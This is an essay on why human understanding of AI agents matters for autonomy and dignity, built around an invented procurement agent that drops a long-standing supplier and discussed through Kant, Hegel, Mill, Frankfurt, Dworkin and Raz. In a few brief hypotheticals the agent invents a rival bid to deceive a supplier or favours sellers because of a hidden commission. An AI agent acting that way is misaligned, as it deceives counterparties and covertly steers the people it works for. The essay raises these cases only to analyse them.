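# Why human understanding of AI agents matters for autonomy and dignity

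## What it means to understand an AI agent, and two reasons to care

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several actions, using software tools and with little supervision at each step. For example, an agent can book a flight, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study written mostly at Google, describes assistants of this kind as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists hold that people must be able to understand such systems to keep their dignity and continue governing their own lives. On one view, understanding is valuable as a means, because it helps people catch errors, object to decisions and make plans. On the other, it is valuable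 for its own sake, even where it changes no outcome. The two views lead to much the same advice as long as agents make mistakes that people can catch, but to different advice once agents become reliable.

Suppose a procurement officer buys parts for a manufacturing firm, and for a year an AI agent has done much of her work. It compares suppliers, negotiates prices by email and places the orders, and she approves the larger ones from a summary. She notices that for two months the agent has ordered nothing from a foundry that has sold castings to the firm for eleven years. The new supplier is a little cheaper and its castings are fine. Then the foundry's owner calls to ask what he did wrong, and she doesn't know.

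The case is invented but plausible. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI at scale to negotiate binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, includes an agent that chooses suppliers by quality history, delivery record and price, then drafts purchase orders for a person to review.

The foundry might also have disappeared for a reason that the officer would never think to look for. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers that run on large language models, the text-generating systems inside most current agents. The model's developer was a better predictor of which side gained than the model's capability. With Alibaba's Qwen models, buyers took between 52.7% and 91.4% of the surplus, the joint gain that buyer and seller divide;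 with Google's Gemini models, the split stayed near even, at 44.3% to 53.9%. The foundry may have lost the account to a hard bargaining style that came with the model and that nobody at the firm chose. Or the agent may have leaned toward certain sellers from the start. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which studies how agents favour items by their source, cites experiments in which agents choosing among tools with the same function showed a systematic bias linked to the provider. Or the foundry may simply have delivered late, since the officer's screen shows the same thing in every case.

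### What there is to understand

The officer wants to understand the agent, but that could mean several things, and she could have one of them without the others.

She might want to know how the model computes. The model at the agent's core turns one piece of text into another through a very large number of arithmetical operations, and a research field is trying to work out what those operations do. A full account of them probably wouldn't teach her anything about castings, and she doesn't always need one. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can come to understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of the model's computation.

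A more obvious question is what the agent did. Researchers developed most explanation methods for older predictive systems, and *From Features to Actions* (2026) formally describes how agents differ from them. A predictive system computes a fixed function, *y* = *f*(*x*), and an explanation covers one input and one output, such as an application and its refusal. An agent produces a trajectory, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₜ), where each *s* is an internal state, each *a* is an action such as sending an email, and each *o* is what the agent observes afterwards. Whether the agent succeeds depends on the whole trajectory. Suppose that in March the agent misread a polite reply from the foundry as a refusal to quote, and then left the foundry out of every later comparison. Each later step would look sensible, and an explanation of the final order would miss the cause. *Interpreting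 Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this dependence of later reasoning on earlier decisions among the basic risks of deploying agents.

Even a complete log would not show which goal the agent was pursuing, because several goals could lead to the same list of orders. The officer asked for "reliable parts at a good price", which the agent had to turn into a specific goal, perhaps the lowest unit price among sellers who deliver within ten days. Gabriel and colleagues say misinterpreted instructions are a likely cause of accidents, and expect the danger to grow as assistants act with less supervision.

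Understanding an agent also means knowing what it would have done if the facts had been different. Would the foundry have kept the account if it had cut its price by three per cent, or answered within the hour? The owner needs to know this more than he needs the history, because he can use it to decide what to change. The officer needs it too, because she has to predict what the agent will do next month.

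Finally, understanding an agent includes knowing the rules of the institution that deployed it: who set its spending limits, whether the finance department told it to prefer sellers who accept late payment, who may overrule it, and where the owner can complain. These rules may not be visible in the model. Zhu and colleagues list four purposes that understanding can serve, and one is knowing who has the authority to decide and who answers for the decision.

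The demand that people understand AI is harder to dismiss if it means understanding the goal, the alternatives and the rules than if it means understanding the computation. Hardly anybody understands the computation in their bank's software, and few people feel less free because of it. But we would expect to learn the goal, the alternatives and the rules from a human colleague who had dropped the same supplier.

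### Understanding, explanation and transparency

Understanding, as used here, is a state of a person. Zhu and colleagues define it as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, one that lets her reason about it and revise her view. What counts as sufficient depends on who she is, what she wants to understand and why. The officer and the engineer who maintains the agent can each understand it well enough for their own jobs while knowing quite different things about it. An account that satisfies a person completely can still be false, so understanding is not a matter of taste.

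An explanation is an account of why something happened or why someone decided it, and it can fail in two ways. Suppose the agent's software displays a sentence saying that the foundry ranked lower because its delivery times varied. The officer may not understand what "varied" means here or how much it counted. Or she may understand the sentence fully, but it may have little to do with what actually drove the choice. Zhu and colleagues separate these failures because fixing one doesn't fix the other. Teaching and practice can help her understand the explanation, while further investigation can show whether the evidence supports it.

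A system is transparent when people can inspect its logs, instructions and rules. A lack of transparency contributes to opacity, where people cannot find out why a system did what it did. People often need access to these records and rules to understand a system, but an officer with four thousand pages of logs and one afternoon to read them may still understand nothing about what it did.

Computer scientists' vocabulary can blur these differences. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* notes that "interpretability" and "explainability" often serve as synonyms. "Explainability" usually refers to techniques for making a model's workings or predictions understandable, though some researchers instead build models that are transparent by design. Such techniques provide explanations and access, but the officer may have both and still not understand the agent. One could test her understanding by asking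 what the agent will do if the new supplier raises its price, then checking whether she is right and can say why. Her confidence would not be enough to show that she understands, and according to Zhu and colleagues, neither would her finding the explanation clear.

### What the officer stands to lose

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. It adds that users also give up considerable authority over how the task gets done, because agents interpret vague instructions. For the officer, this covers two different losses.

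She may lose authority over her own conduct. She approves orders, turns callers away and defends the month's spending to her manager. If the only reason she can give for doing these things is the agent's summary, then something she cannot see is steering her actions.

She may also lose authority over what is done in her name. The agent writes to the foundry as her firm's buyer. She did not write those emails, but they commit her, and the owner holds her to them. A system that only gave advice would not take this authority from her, because it never acts, though she might follow its advice blindly. She could also use her own judgement in everything she does herself while the agent sends emails she would be ashamed to sign.

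An approval button restores less of either kind of authority than it seems to. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use something an AI system generated does not by itself give a person control over the action it implements. By the time the order reaches the officer's screen, the negotiation is over and the foundry is no longer among the options. She can refuse the new supplier, but she can't choose the old one unless she knows about it.

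In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to govern her own life by reasons and values that are her own. (Engineers use the word for a machine's ability to act without supervision.) Dignity is the standing of a person as someone whom others may not treat merely as a thing or a tool, an idea that owes its modern form largely to Immanuel Kant. Kant tied the two closely together, and Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, quotes his claim that autonomy "has an unconditioned and incomparable worth". But an act can offend a person's dignity without reducing her autonomy. A surgeon who mocks the body of an anaesthetised patient offends her dignity, even though she can't govern anything at the time. The foundry's owner, by contrast, can look for other customers and run his life as he thinks best, so his autonomy is more or less intact. But if nobody at the firm can give him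 a reason after eleven years, he may say that it has treated him like a row in a table. Whether that is an insult to his dignity or only bad manners is debatable, but his complaint is different from the officer's.

### Two distinctions in value

People can value understanding "as a means" or "as an end", but philosophers long confused this contrast with a second one. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes how people value a thing from where its value comes from.

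The distinction between instrumental and final value is about how people value things. They value money and household chores instrumentally, for the sake of something else, while an evening with an old friend has final value because they value it for its own sake. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value is about where the value comes from. Intrinsic value comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic value comes from something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the philosopher G. E. Moore's test for intrinsic value, which is to imagine the thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would still be good. The pleasure of a warm bath might pass. Langton's example of a wedding ring that someone values for its association with his marriage would not, since an identical ring in the jeweller's window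 lacks that association.

Separating the contrasts shows that a thing can be valued for its own sake and still owe its value to a relation, a combination that the usual opposition of "intrinsic" and "instrumental" hides. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat, in a passage that Tucker quotes at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want mink coats will not exchange them for plastic parkas, even parkas that keep out the cold better, so they do not value the coat only as a means. Yet its value depends on many facts about human bodies, markets and symbols. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept the conclusion but think Korsgaard's argument for it is flawed. They object that the "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features that make it valuable or whatever makes those features count. For example, the positions of the pieces make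 a chess move legal, but they do so because of the conventions of the game. As they use the term, a thing's value is still intrinsic if people's desires confer it because of the thing's internal features. They therefore prefer cases in which the relation is itself the valuable feature, such as an original painting that people value for its own sake because it is the artist's own work and not a copy.

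Korsgaard defined instrumental value by the way people value things. Langton objects that things can have instrumental value that nobody appreciates, as penicillin did for thousands of years before anyone knew it was useful. So understanding why the agent dropped the foundry could be useful to the officer even if she doesn't care about the reason.

Not everyone accepts the combination. Tucker argues that the familiar examples fail on every account of final value their defenders have offered, because one cannot explain the value of the coat, or of examples like the painting (Abraham Lincoln's pen, Princess Diana's dress), without mentioning the value of something else. He thinks these things have sentimental value. The objection could also apply to understanding. If understanding matters only because autonomy matters, its value derives from autonomy's and, by Tucker's test, is not final. One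 reply is that understanding is good without any such support. The philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of intrinsic goods, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes it beside knowledge and wisdom. Another reply is that understanding is part of autonomy rather than a tool for securing it, though a strict reader of Tucker might call that derivative too.

For practical purposes, the parka is more useful than the label. Would the officer lose something by accepting an agent that never made a mistake if she could never know why it did anything? Someone who values understanding only as a means should say that it depends on the other effects of accepting, while someone who values it as an end thinks that not knowing why is already a loss.

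### The argument in steps

Stated as premises, the case for understanding AI agents runs as follows.

1. It matters that people govern their own lives, by reasons and values that are their own.
2. To govern her own life, a person needs a certain grasp of what shapes her actions and the actions that others take in her name.
3. AI agents now shape both.
4. So people should be able to understand the AI agents that shape their actions or act in their name.

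Few people reject premise 1, and the officer's working day illustrates premise 3 fairly well. The conclusion requires only that people be *able* to understand, so the officer remains free not to bother. It also assumes, without saying so, that the burden is bearable. Zhu and colleagues, who favour designing AI systems around human understanding, concede that pursuing it consumes resources and that nobody should do so without regard to the burden or to consent.

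The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Proponents of both the means view and the end view accept it, but they interpret "needs" differently. On the means view, the need is causal. Understanding why the agent dropped the foundry lets the officer correct a mistake, answer the owner and plan the next quarter, which keeps her in charge. If a good auditor or a long record of sound decisions would secure the same results, she no longer needs to understand why. On the end view, acting for reasons one understands is itself part of governing one's life, so no auditor can do it for her.

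The objection that a reliable system needs no explanation therefore threatens the means view more directly. The end view faces a different problem. Drivers know almost nothing about fuel injection, which affects many of their journeys, yet nobody thinks they are less in charge of their lives as a result. Defenders of the end view have to explain why failing to understand a purchasing agent is different.

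## Kant, Hegel and Mill on thinking for oneself, 1784 to 1859

Immanuel Kant, G. W. F. Hegel and John Stuart Mill, who supplied much of the vocabulary of the present debate, each tied freedom to the use of one's own mind. They had different concerns, though, and it is easy to read too much into their famous passages. None of the three claimed that autonomy requires people to understand everything they rely on, and it can't require this if drivers can govern their own lives without understanding fuel injection.

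### Kant on letting others do the thinking

In 1783 the Berlin clergyman Johann Friedrich Zöllner asked in a monthly journal what enlightenment was, and said the question should be answered before anyone began to enlighten others. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, traces two major replies, by Moses Mendelssohn and Kant. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defined enlightenment as people's emergence from an immaturity that is their own fault. He used "immaturity" to mean the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. This immaturity is a person's own fault when it comes from a lack of courage rather than intelligence. The German word, *Unmündigkeit*, also had a legal sense, describing people who needed a guardian to speak for them, such as children and the women of Kant's Prussia.

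Kant describes people who let a book understand for them, a spiritual adviser act as their conscience, and a doctor decide their diet. "I need not think, if only I can pay," he writes. The guardians help keep them dependent by confining them to a walking cart, like toddlers, and warning them that walking on their own is dangerous, although a few falls would teach them to walk.

According to *Kant on Enlightenment*, thinking in Kant's essay means forming a belief because one appreciates the reasons for it, and people can fall short of this in two ways. Someone in the walking cart adopts a belief without seeing any grounds for it, as the procurement officer does if she approves the agent's ranking with no idea what supports it. Someone in leading strings, the reins Prussian adults used to steer small children, can see the grounds but lets another person direct her anyway. The officer is in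 this position if she has read the delivery records and thinks the foundry is the better choice, but approves the ranking because arguing is tiresome. A better explanation of the ranking might help her in the first case, but it would not help in the second.

Kant blames people who could think for themselves but won't, and guardians who stop them from trying. He doesn't discuss someone who, like the officer, wants to think but has no access to the reasons. A firm that deploys an agent without keeping usable records is arguably acting as a guardian, though it may only have wanted to save money, not to keep people docile as Kant's guardians do.

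Kant's motto is "Have courage to make use of your own understanding!", but he also asks less of people at work than this suggests. He calls the use of reason in a post or office "private", and allows superiors to restrict it tightly. A soldier must obey orders and a clergyman must teach his church's creed, although both may criticise their institutions in print, which Kant calls the "public" use of reason. The officer at her desk is using her reason privately in this sense, so Kant could let her firm tell her to approve whatever the system recommends, as long as she stayed free to publish her doubts about such systems. To criticise them well, she would need to know something about how they work, but not necessarily why this foundry lost its account.

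Kant objects most strongly to arrangements that nobody may reopen. He argues that a synod can't bind itself for ever to an unalterable creed, even if the highest authorities ratify the agreement. A person may postpone his own enlightenment, but to renounce it is to violate "the sacred right of humanity". If this argument extends to delegation, it counts against a firm letting its staff lose the ability to judge suppliers without an AI purchasing agent, but not against using one for a year.

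### Autonomy and dignity in the *Groundwork*

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asked how a moral command can bind people who would rather not obey it. Much practical advice applies only to people who have a particular goal. A trader who wants to keep his good name ought not to lie, but if he stops caring about his name, the advice no longer applies. A moral command holds whatever he wants. Kant's test is whether a person could will that the principle behind her action become a law for everyone. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will break fails this test, because if everyone in distress did the same, lenders would not believe such promises.

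Kant argues that a command of this sort can't come from outside the will. If it did, people would need some interest in obeying it, such as fear or hope of reward, and it would bind only those who had that interest. So the moral law must be one that a rational will gives itself. Kant calls this property of the will autonomy. He calls it heteronomy when the will takes its law from elsewhere, including from the things it desires.

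Kant's concept of autonomy differs from the modern idea of running one's own life. A woman who chooses her career, city and friends entirely by taste runs her own life by most modern standards, but Kant would say she takes her principles from the objects of her desire. A prisoner with almost nothing to choose between can still act autonomously in Kant's sense by keeping a promise because it is right. Every rational will has this autonomy, so a purchasing system can't reduce it by producing unreadable logs. Showing that opaque agents weaken people's control over their work or money requires the modern concept and an argument that Kant didn't provide.

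Kant bases dignity on autonomy. He imagines a "realm of ends", an ideal community whose members are subject only to laws that they also give themselves. Everything in it has either a price, which means that something equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, which means that it has no equivalent. Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have an "affective" price because people enjoy them. Morality has dignity, and so does humanity in so far as it is capable of morality.

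On Kant's account, the foundry's castings have a price, and the firm did nothing wrong simply by replacing them with equivalent ones. The foundry's owner has dignity, which depends on his capacity for morality, so he keeps it however little he understands of the decision. If the firm wronged him, it must have done so in how it treated him. Writers who bring Kant into the debate about AI, as Brand and Nannini do, therefore have to say what was wrong with that treatment.

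Kant comes closer to a duty to understand things in a passage about a man who has a talent but prefers amusement to the trouble of developing it. Kant concludes that a rational being necessarily wills the development of his faculties. But this is a wide duty, which sets an aim and lets people decide which faculties to train and how far. An officer who hands purchasing to an AI agent and takes up structural engineering has not obviously broken it.

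### What a person must know in order to agree

Kant's most useful idea for this debate is probably his formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food without either wronging the other. But Kant argues that a borrower who makes a false promise does wrong the lender, because the lender "cannot possibly agree" to such treatment.

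In Kant's example of the false promise, the lender cannot agree to the borrower's deception, whether or not she would object to it. *Never Merely as a Means* examines the account of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who considers whether the other person could consent to the principle on which one acts. For O'Neill, respect consists largely in giving people a real chance to accept or refuse, so a person's silence proves little if she had no way of refusing. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, says that a person can assent to an action only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. If a lender sees through the false promise and hands over the money anyway, Korsgaard argues, she is making a gift rather than accepting a false promise. The borrower's scheme can exist only while the lender doesn't know the promise is false. In deception, Korsgaard writes, "Your reason is worked,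 like a machine". She concludes that any action whose nature and success depend on another's ignorance or powerlessness treats that person merely as a means.

This ties dignity to knowledge more closely than anything else in Kant, but it applies to only some opaque decisions. If the purchasing agent invents a rival bid to push the foundry's price down, the trick works only because the owner doesn't know about it, and the firm has used him by means of a lie. If the agent drops the foundry and nobody can say why, the decision doesn't depend on the owner's ignorance, because it would have taken effect just as well if he had known the reason.

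The officer may have the stronger complaint. Korsgaard says that everyone who contributes to a joint project must be in a position to choose whether to contribute to its end. Suppose the finance department has told the agent to prefer sellers who accept late payment, and has kept this from the officer. Her approvals then serve an end she never had the chance to choose. If the agent merely misread an email, the software was faulty, but nobody hid an end from her.

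Critics doubt that a person's ignorance is enough to show that he was wronged, even where the action depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes young hikers, lost on a mountain, who secretly follow a stranger down because they are embarrassed to ask for help. They keep him from choosing whether to guide them, yet it seems odd to say that they wrong him. One way to fix the formula is to apply it only where the person has a right to make the choice. *Never Merely as a Means* similarly holds that consent matters only where acting without it would violate a duty that depends on consent. Either way, we must know what the firm owes the foundry's owner before we can use the formula to show that the firm's silence wronged him.

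### Hegel on being at home in institutions

Hegel's *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821) explains more fully what people need to know about rules. Hegel thinks freedom must be more than the ability to choose whatever one wants, because a person who does this still depends on wants she merely happens to have. His model of a fuller freedom is friendship. Friends limit themselves for each other's sake without feeling the limits as foreign, because each is at home in the relationship. Hegel extends this idea to the family, the market and the state. People are free in these institutions when the institutions secure their freedom and they can recognise this, and so see the demands on them as worth endorsing.

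The absence of this is usually called alienation. In *Hegel's Social Philosophy*, Michael Hardimon (1994) separates objective alienation, in which the social world is not fit to be a home, from subjective alienation, in which people fail to see it as one. An explanation can cure only subjective alienation. A supplier who learns that the agent favours sellers willing to wait four months for their money understands the rule but has good reason to resent it. It would be worse if the explanation made him content. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who has brought Hegel into the debate about AI, is concerned with people's ability to take a reflective stance of this kind, which may be one of rejection.

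Hegel is most concrete when he writes about law. The tyrant Dionysius hung his laws so high that no citizen could read them, and Hegel considers it the same injustice to bury laws in learned books and a foreign language. When lawyers conduct a court case in terms the parties can't follow, he argues, the parties are present only physically, and whatever right they obtain comes to them as an external fate. Hegel says that such people live under guardianship, a word from the same family as Kant's.

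Hegel's complaint applies even when the court decides the case correctly. A litigant who rightly wins still lacks something if he couldn't follow how it happened. That makes the passage an early statement of the end view, though Hegel confines it to a person's own rights before a public court. A private firm's purchasing decision is a quite different case, and he gives no reason to think that every customer or supplier may demand to understand how it was made.

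Hegel grants each person a right to see for herself that what she must recognise as valid is good. But he adds that her insight may be mere opinion, and that the law binds her whether or not she is convinced. Critics have long suspected that this view reconciles people to the state too easily.

### Mill's automatons

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill is more interested in what happens to people who let others choose for them than in whether institutions deserve endorsement. He argues that a person who lets the world pick his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate, as apes do. "He who chooses his plan for himself, employs all his faculties," Mill writes. He has to observe, foresee consequences, gather material for a decision, judge between options, and stick to his decision. Mill compares these powers to muscles, which improve only with use.

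Mill then allows that somebody might guide a person along a good path and keep him out of harm's way without any of this, but he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagines "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the men and women of his own day for these automatons, though he considers those people starved specimens of what human nature could produce.

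The passage concerns exchanging people for machines, so it doesn't address people who use AI agents to free up time for other things. The officer might choose her plan of life with more care because an agent has taken over her invoices. Mill's remark about the well-guided man is closer to her case. Mill thinks the man lacks something, even though his guide makes no mistakes and he comes to no harm.

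Mill may value choice because it makes people happier or because it is part of being happy. He was a utilitarian who judged all ethical questions ultimately by utility, which favours reading choice as a means to happiness. People differ, so a life that suits one person will not suit another, and each is usually best placed to find out what suits her. Faculties she has not trained will fail her when she needs them. Mill also addresses readers who don't care for liberty and tries to show them what they gain from people who use it, such as discoveries and better ways of living. On this reading, replacing people with automatons would be a loss simply because machines enjoy nothing, and the man whom others guide well is badly off because his guide may one day fail him.

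The other reading starts from the chapter's title, in which Mill calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being". He complains that most people do not value individual spontaneity for its own sake. Where custom rules in place of a person's own character, he says, "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness" is missing, along with the chief ingredient of progress. Mill therefore seems to value individuality both as a part of happiness and as a means to progress. He can hold both views because, as he argues two years later in *Utilitarianism*, things such as virtue and music can be parts of happiness as well as means to it. The exercise of choice would then have final value, although that value would still come from the value of happiness as a whole. Korsgaard's distinctions allow this combination, but Tucker would reject it.

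The second reading fits the chapter better, because the first, which treats judgement as a means, requires denying what Mill stipulates about the man on the good path. But on either reading, Mill values the exercise of judgement. Knowing how a tool works contributes to that only when it gives a person something to judge.

### Trusting experts

Kant, Hegel and Mill all had to rely every day on things they didn't fully understand. Kant's example of the doctor invites the objection that nobody can avoid such reliance, and *Kant on Enlightenment* concedes that he is too drastic, since paying specialists is often efficient. Some philosophers go further and treat trust as a condition of freedom. Wright (2019), in a dissertation on Kant and truthfulness, argues that people can't make robust choices or give informed consent without rational trust in some expert sources. In the twentieth century,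 Joseph Raz defended deference to authority on grounds of reason.

Kant did not generally object to taking other people's word. He thought a report of a great man's death could become knowledge once the local authorities had announced the burial. *Kant on Enlightenment* follows the philosopher Axel Gelfert in limiting "think for yourself" to matters that reason can settle without experience, above all morality and religion. A clergyman can advise, but he can't take over responsibility for what his parishioner does. Kant even mocks a scholar who, when a servant screamed that a room was on fire, replied that such things were his wife's concern.

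So the officer may trust the agent's account of the foundry's delivery record. But she has to decide for herself whether it is decent to drop a supplier of eleven years without a word. To do that, she needs to understand enough to notice that the question has come up.

Hegel thinks that most citizens relate to their state through a trust that can develop into more educated insight, and that senior officials understand the state's needs better than the public does. People walk home safely at night without thinking about the institutions that make it possible. But he requires that this trust be able to become insight, so the rules must be open to those who live under them and must look reasonable to someone who takes the trouble to examine them. An employee who has never read the agent's spending rules can meet this condition, but not if the employer refuses to disclose them.

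Mill thinks it absurd for people to live as though nobody had learned anything before they were born. He says an ordinary person can follow the lead of wiser people, provided he does so "with his eyes open". His example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge shows what this involves. If there is no time to warn the man, an official may seize him and turn him back. But if the danger is uncertain, the official should warn him and let him decide whether to cross. The man doesn't need to understand engineering, because he can take the official's word about the bridge and still judge whether his errand is worth the risk.

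Meeting these demands takes much less than understanding the model inside an agent, but it can be harder with an agent than in the bridge example. The official reports a danger and the traveller decides what to do about it. The officer's agent chose its own standard for "reliable", applied it and sent her a ranking, which combined facts she could reasonably take on trust with a judgement she should have made herself.

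## Modern accounts of autonomy and of the value of understanding, 1971 to 2010

Kant attributed autonomy to every rational will, but since about 1970 philosophers have mostly discussed a kind that people can lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls this personal autonomy, which requires that a person's reasons and motives not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. Most accounts require that she be competent to reason and control herself, and that the desires she acts on be authentically hers.

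It is harder to say whether she must also know where her desires and beliefs came from. She can't know all of it, since nobody can trace how her parents, her schoolfriends and twenty years of advertising shaped her. As the Encyclopedia points out, any plausible account has to count most adults as autonomous in the basic sense, so not every hidden influence can defeat autonomy. Suppose the company that supplies the procurement officer's AI agent earns a commission from certain sellers, and the agent favors them in a way she can't see. Accounts of autonomy differ on whether this makes her less autonomous.

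### Endorsing one's desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. Many animals want things, but people also want to have some desires and to be rid of others. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's desires a second-order desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has a "second-order volition". A creature without such volitions doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act, and Frankfurt calls it a "wanton" even if it reasons well about how to get what it wants.

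He illustrates this with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving, and when it makes him take the drug, he can say that a force other than his own has moved him. The wanton addict has no view about his craving. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks he still takes the drug of his own free will, since he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

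For Frankfurt, it doesn't matter how the willing addict came to have the craving. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the man an addict, and says that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who turn on the same light at the same moment from different switches, each unaware of the other.

On this account, ignorance of an outside influence does not make a person unfree. If the officer wants a desire for cheap, sound castings to move her, and it does, she approves the order of her own free will, even though she was shown that order because of a commission. Frankfurt also considers someone who loses his freedom of action without noticing. This person can no longer do everything he wants, but his will may be as free as before, because he forms his desires and makes his decisions just as he did. The officer is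 in much the same position when the foundry drops off her list.

Frankfurt's essay is about free will, but others later adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Critics object that manipulation can also shape second-order desires. A woman raised to be submissive may approve of her submissiveness because of that upbringing. We could ask whether she also endorses her approval, but the same doubt applies to that endorsement and to every further one. The model also does little to explain the officer's problem, because the agent changes what she believes about suppliers and leaves her desires as they were.

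### How a desire was acquired

Gerald Dworkin, in papers from the 1970s and in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), added a condition that deals with manipulation more directly. A person's reflection must have "procedural independence", meaning that others have not influenced her in ways that undermine her ability to reflect. Hypnosis and subliminal suggestion undermine that ability, while a good education improves it. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, says that such a theory must spell out these conditions but puts no limits on a person's values, provided she accepts them on her own. Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person could be a follower as easily as a leader. He later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires, and required only that they be able to ask whether they do.

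Dworkin holds that ignorance of an influence does not by itself defeat autonomy, because autonomy depends on how the influence works. The officer may have picked up her taste for hard bargaining from a teacher she has forgotten, without its harming her judgement. The commission is more troubling, since she may reason well about a ranking that somebody has rigged. Dworkin borrows an example from John Locke about a man in a cell who believes that every door is locked when one is open. The man is at liberty to leave, but given what he believes, he can't use that liberty. Dworkin concludes that deception can limit people's self-determination without restricting their liberty. Like the man in the cell, the officer is at liberty to act, since she can ring the foundry and order castings.

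John Christman proposed a more definite test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The test also applies naturally to her reliance on the agent. She might not object if she learned that the agent prefers sellers with complete delivery records, but she would probably object to the commission. The test doesn't require her to know about either one. But to apply it, somebody has to be able to find out how the agent influences her, which is impossible if the agent is opaque to everyone.

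### Raz's three conditions

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

Raz uses two stories to explain what makes a range of options adequate. In the first, a man is trapped in a pit for life. He has enough food, and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so she can think only about escape. Neither has an autonomous life, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all matters of life and death. Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good options, which *Revisiting Raz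 on Autonomy* considers too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, likewise argues that some people may need access to immoral options for their range to be adequate.

Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes options away, while manipulation leaves them in place and distorts how a person makes decisions or forms preferences. Raz thinks both insult people by treating them as less than autonomous. Bad weather can remove as many options as coercion does without treating anyone this way.

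For Raz, then, it matters who is behind a hidden influence. If the agent favours certain sellers because of an accident in its training, nobody has manipulated the officer, although she may buy badly. If the supplier built in the preference to earn its commission, it has manipulated her, and the scheme depends on her not knowing. Ignorance can also matter without a manipulator because, as Kirby (2017) notes in *The Service Conception*, Raz holds that autonomous decisions must be informed. Still, not learning of one foundry barely affects the officer's range of options in life. An agent that decided which job offers, flats and invitations reached her would come closer to the damage Raz has in mind.

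### Autonomy in social relations

Relational accounts developed largely from feminist criticism of the idea that an autonomous person is self-sufficient. Some of their defenders claim only that people acquire the abilities that autonomy requires, such as reasoning and self-trust, from other people. Others argue that a person's social position is part of what makes her autonomous. Marina Oshana discusses a man who chooses slavery and is content with it. Even if he endorses his desires and nobody has tampered with his reflection, Oshana denies that he is autonomous, because someone else has power over how he lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such views reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of. They might deny, for instance, that a monk who vows obedience is autonomous.

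Oshana's slave lacks control, not knowledge. An employee who has read every rule in the agent's settings but can't change any has less control than one who has never read them but may switch the agent off. On Oshana's view, ignorance of an influence defeats autonomy only when it leaves someone else in control. Ignorance often does this, since the officer can hardly contest a commission she has never heard of.

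Andrea Westlund's account bears more directly on the foundry owner's telephone call. For her, being autonomous includes being ready to answer for one's commitments when other people challenge them. The answer doesn't have to succeed, so the officer loses no autonomy by telling the owner that she doesn't know but will find out. If the firm's records make it impossible to find out, her readiness doesn't help him. After twenty such calls she may stop offering, and she will then have lost some of the readiness that Westlund counts as part of autonomy.

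### When deferring to a system is justified

None of these accounts treats every kind of ignorance as a threat to autonomy, so a person may be able to govern her own life while relying on things she doesn't understand. Raz's theory of authority is an attempt to say when she can. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do.

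Raz's normal justification thesis, as quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that one person has authority over another if the other "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. His dependence thesis is that the directives must rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives them. A directive then replaces that person's own weighing of those reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

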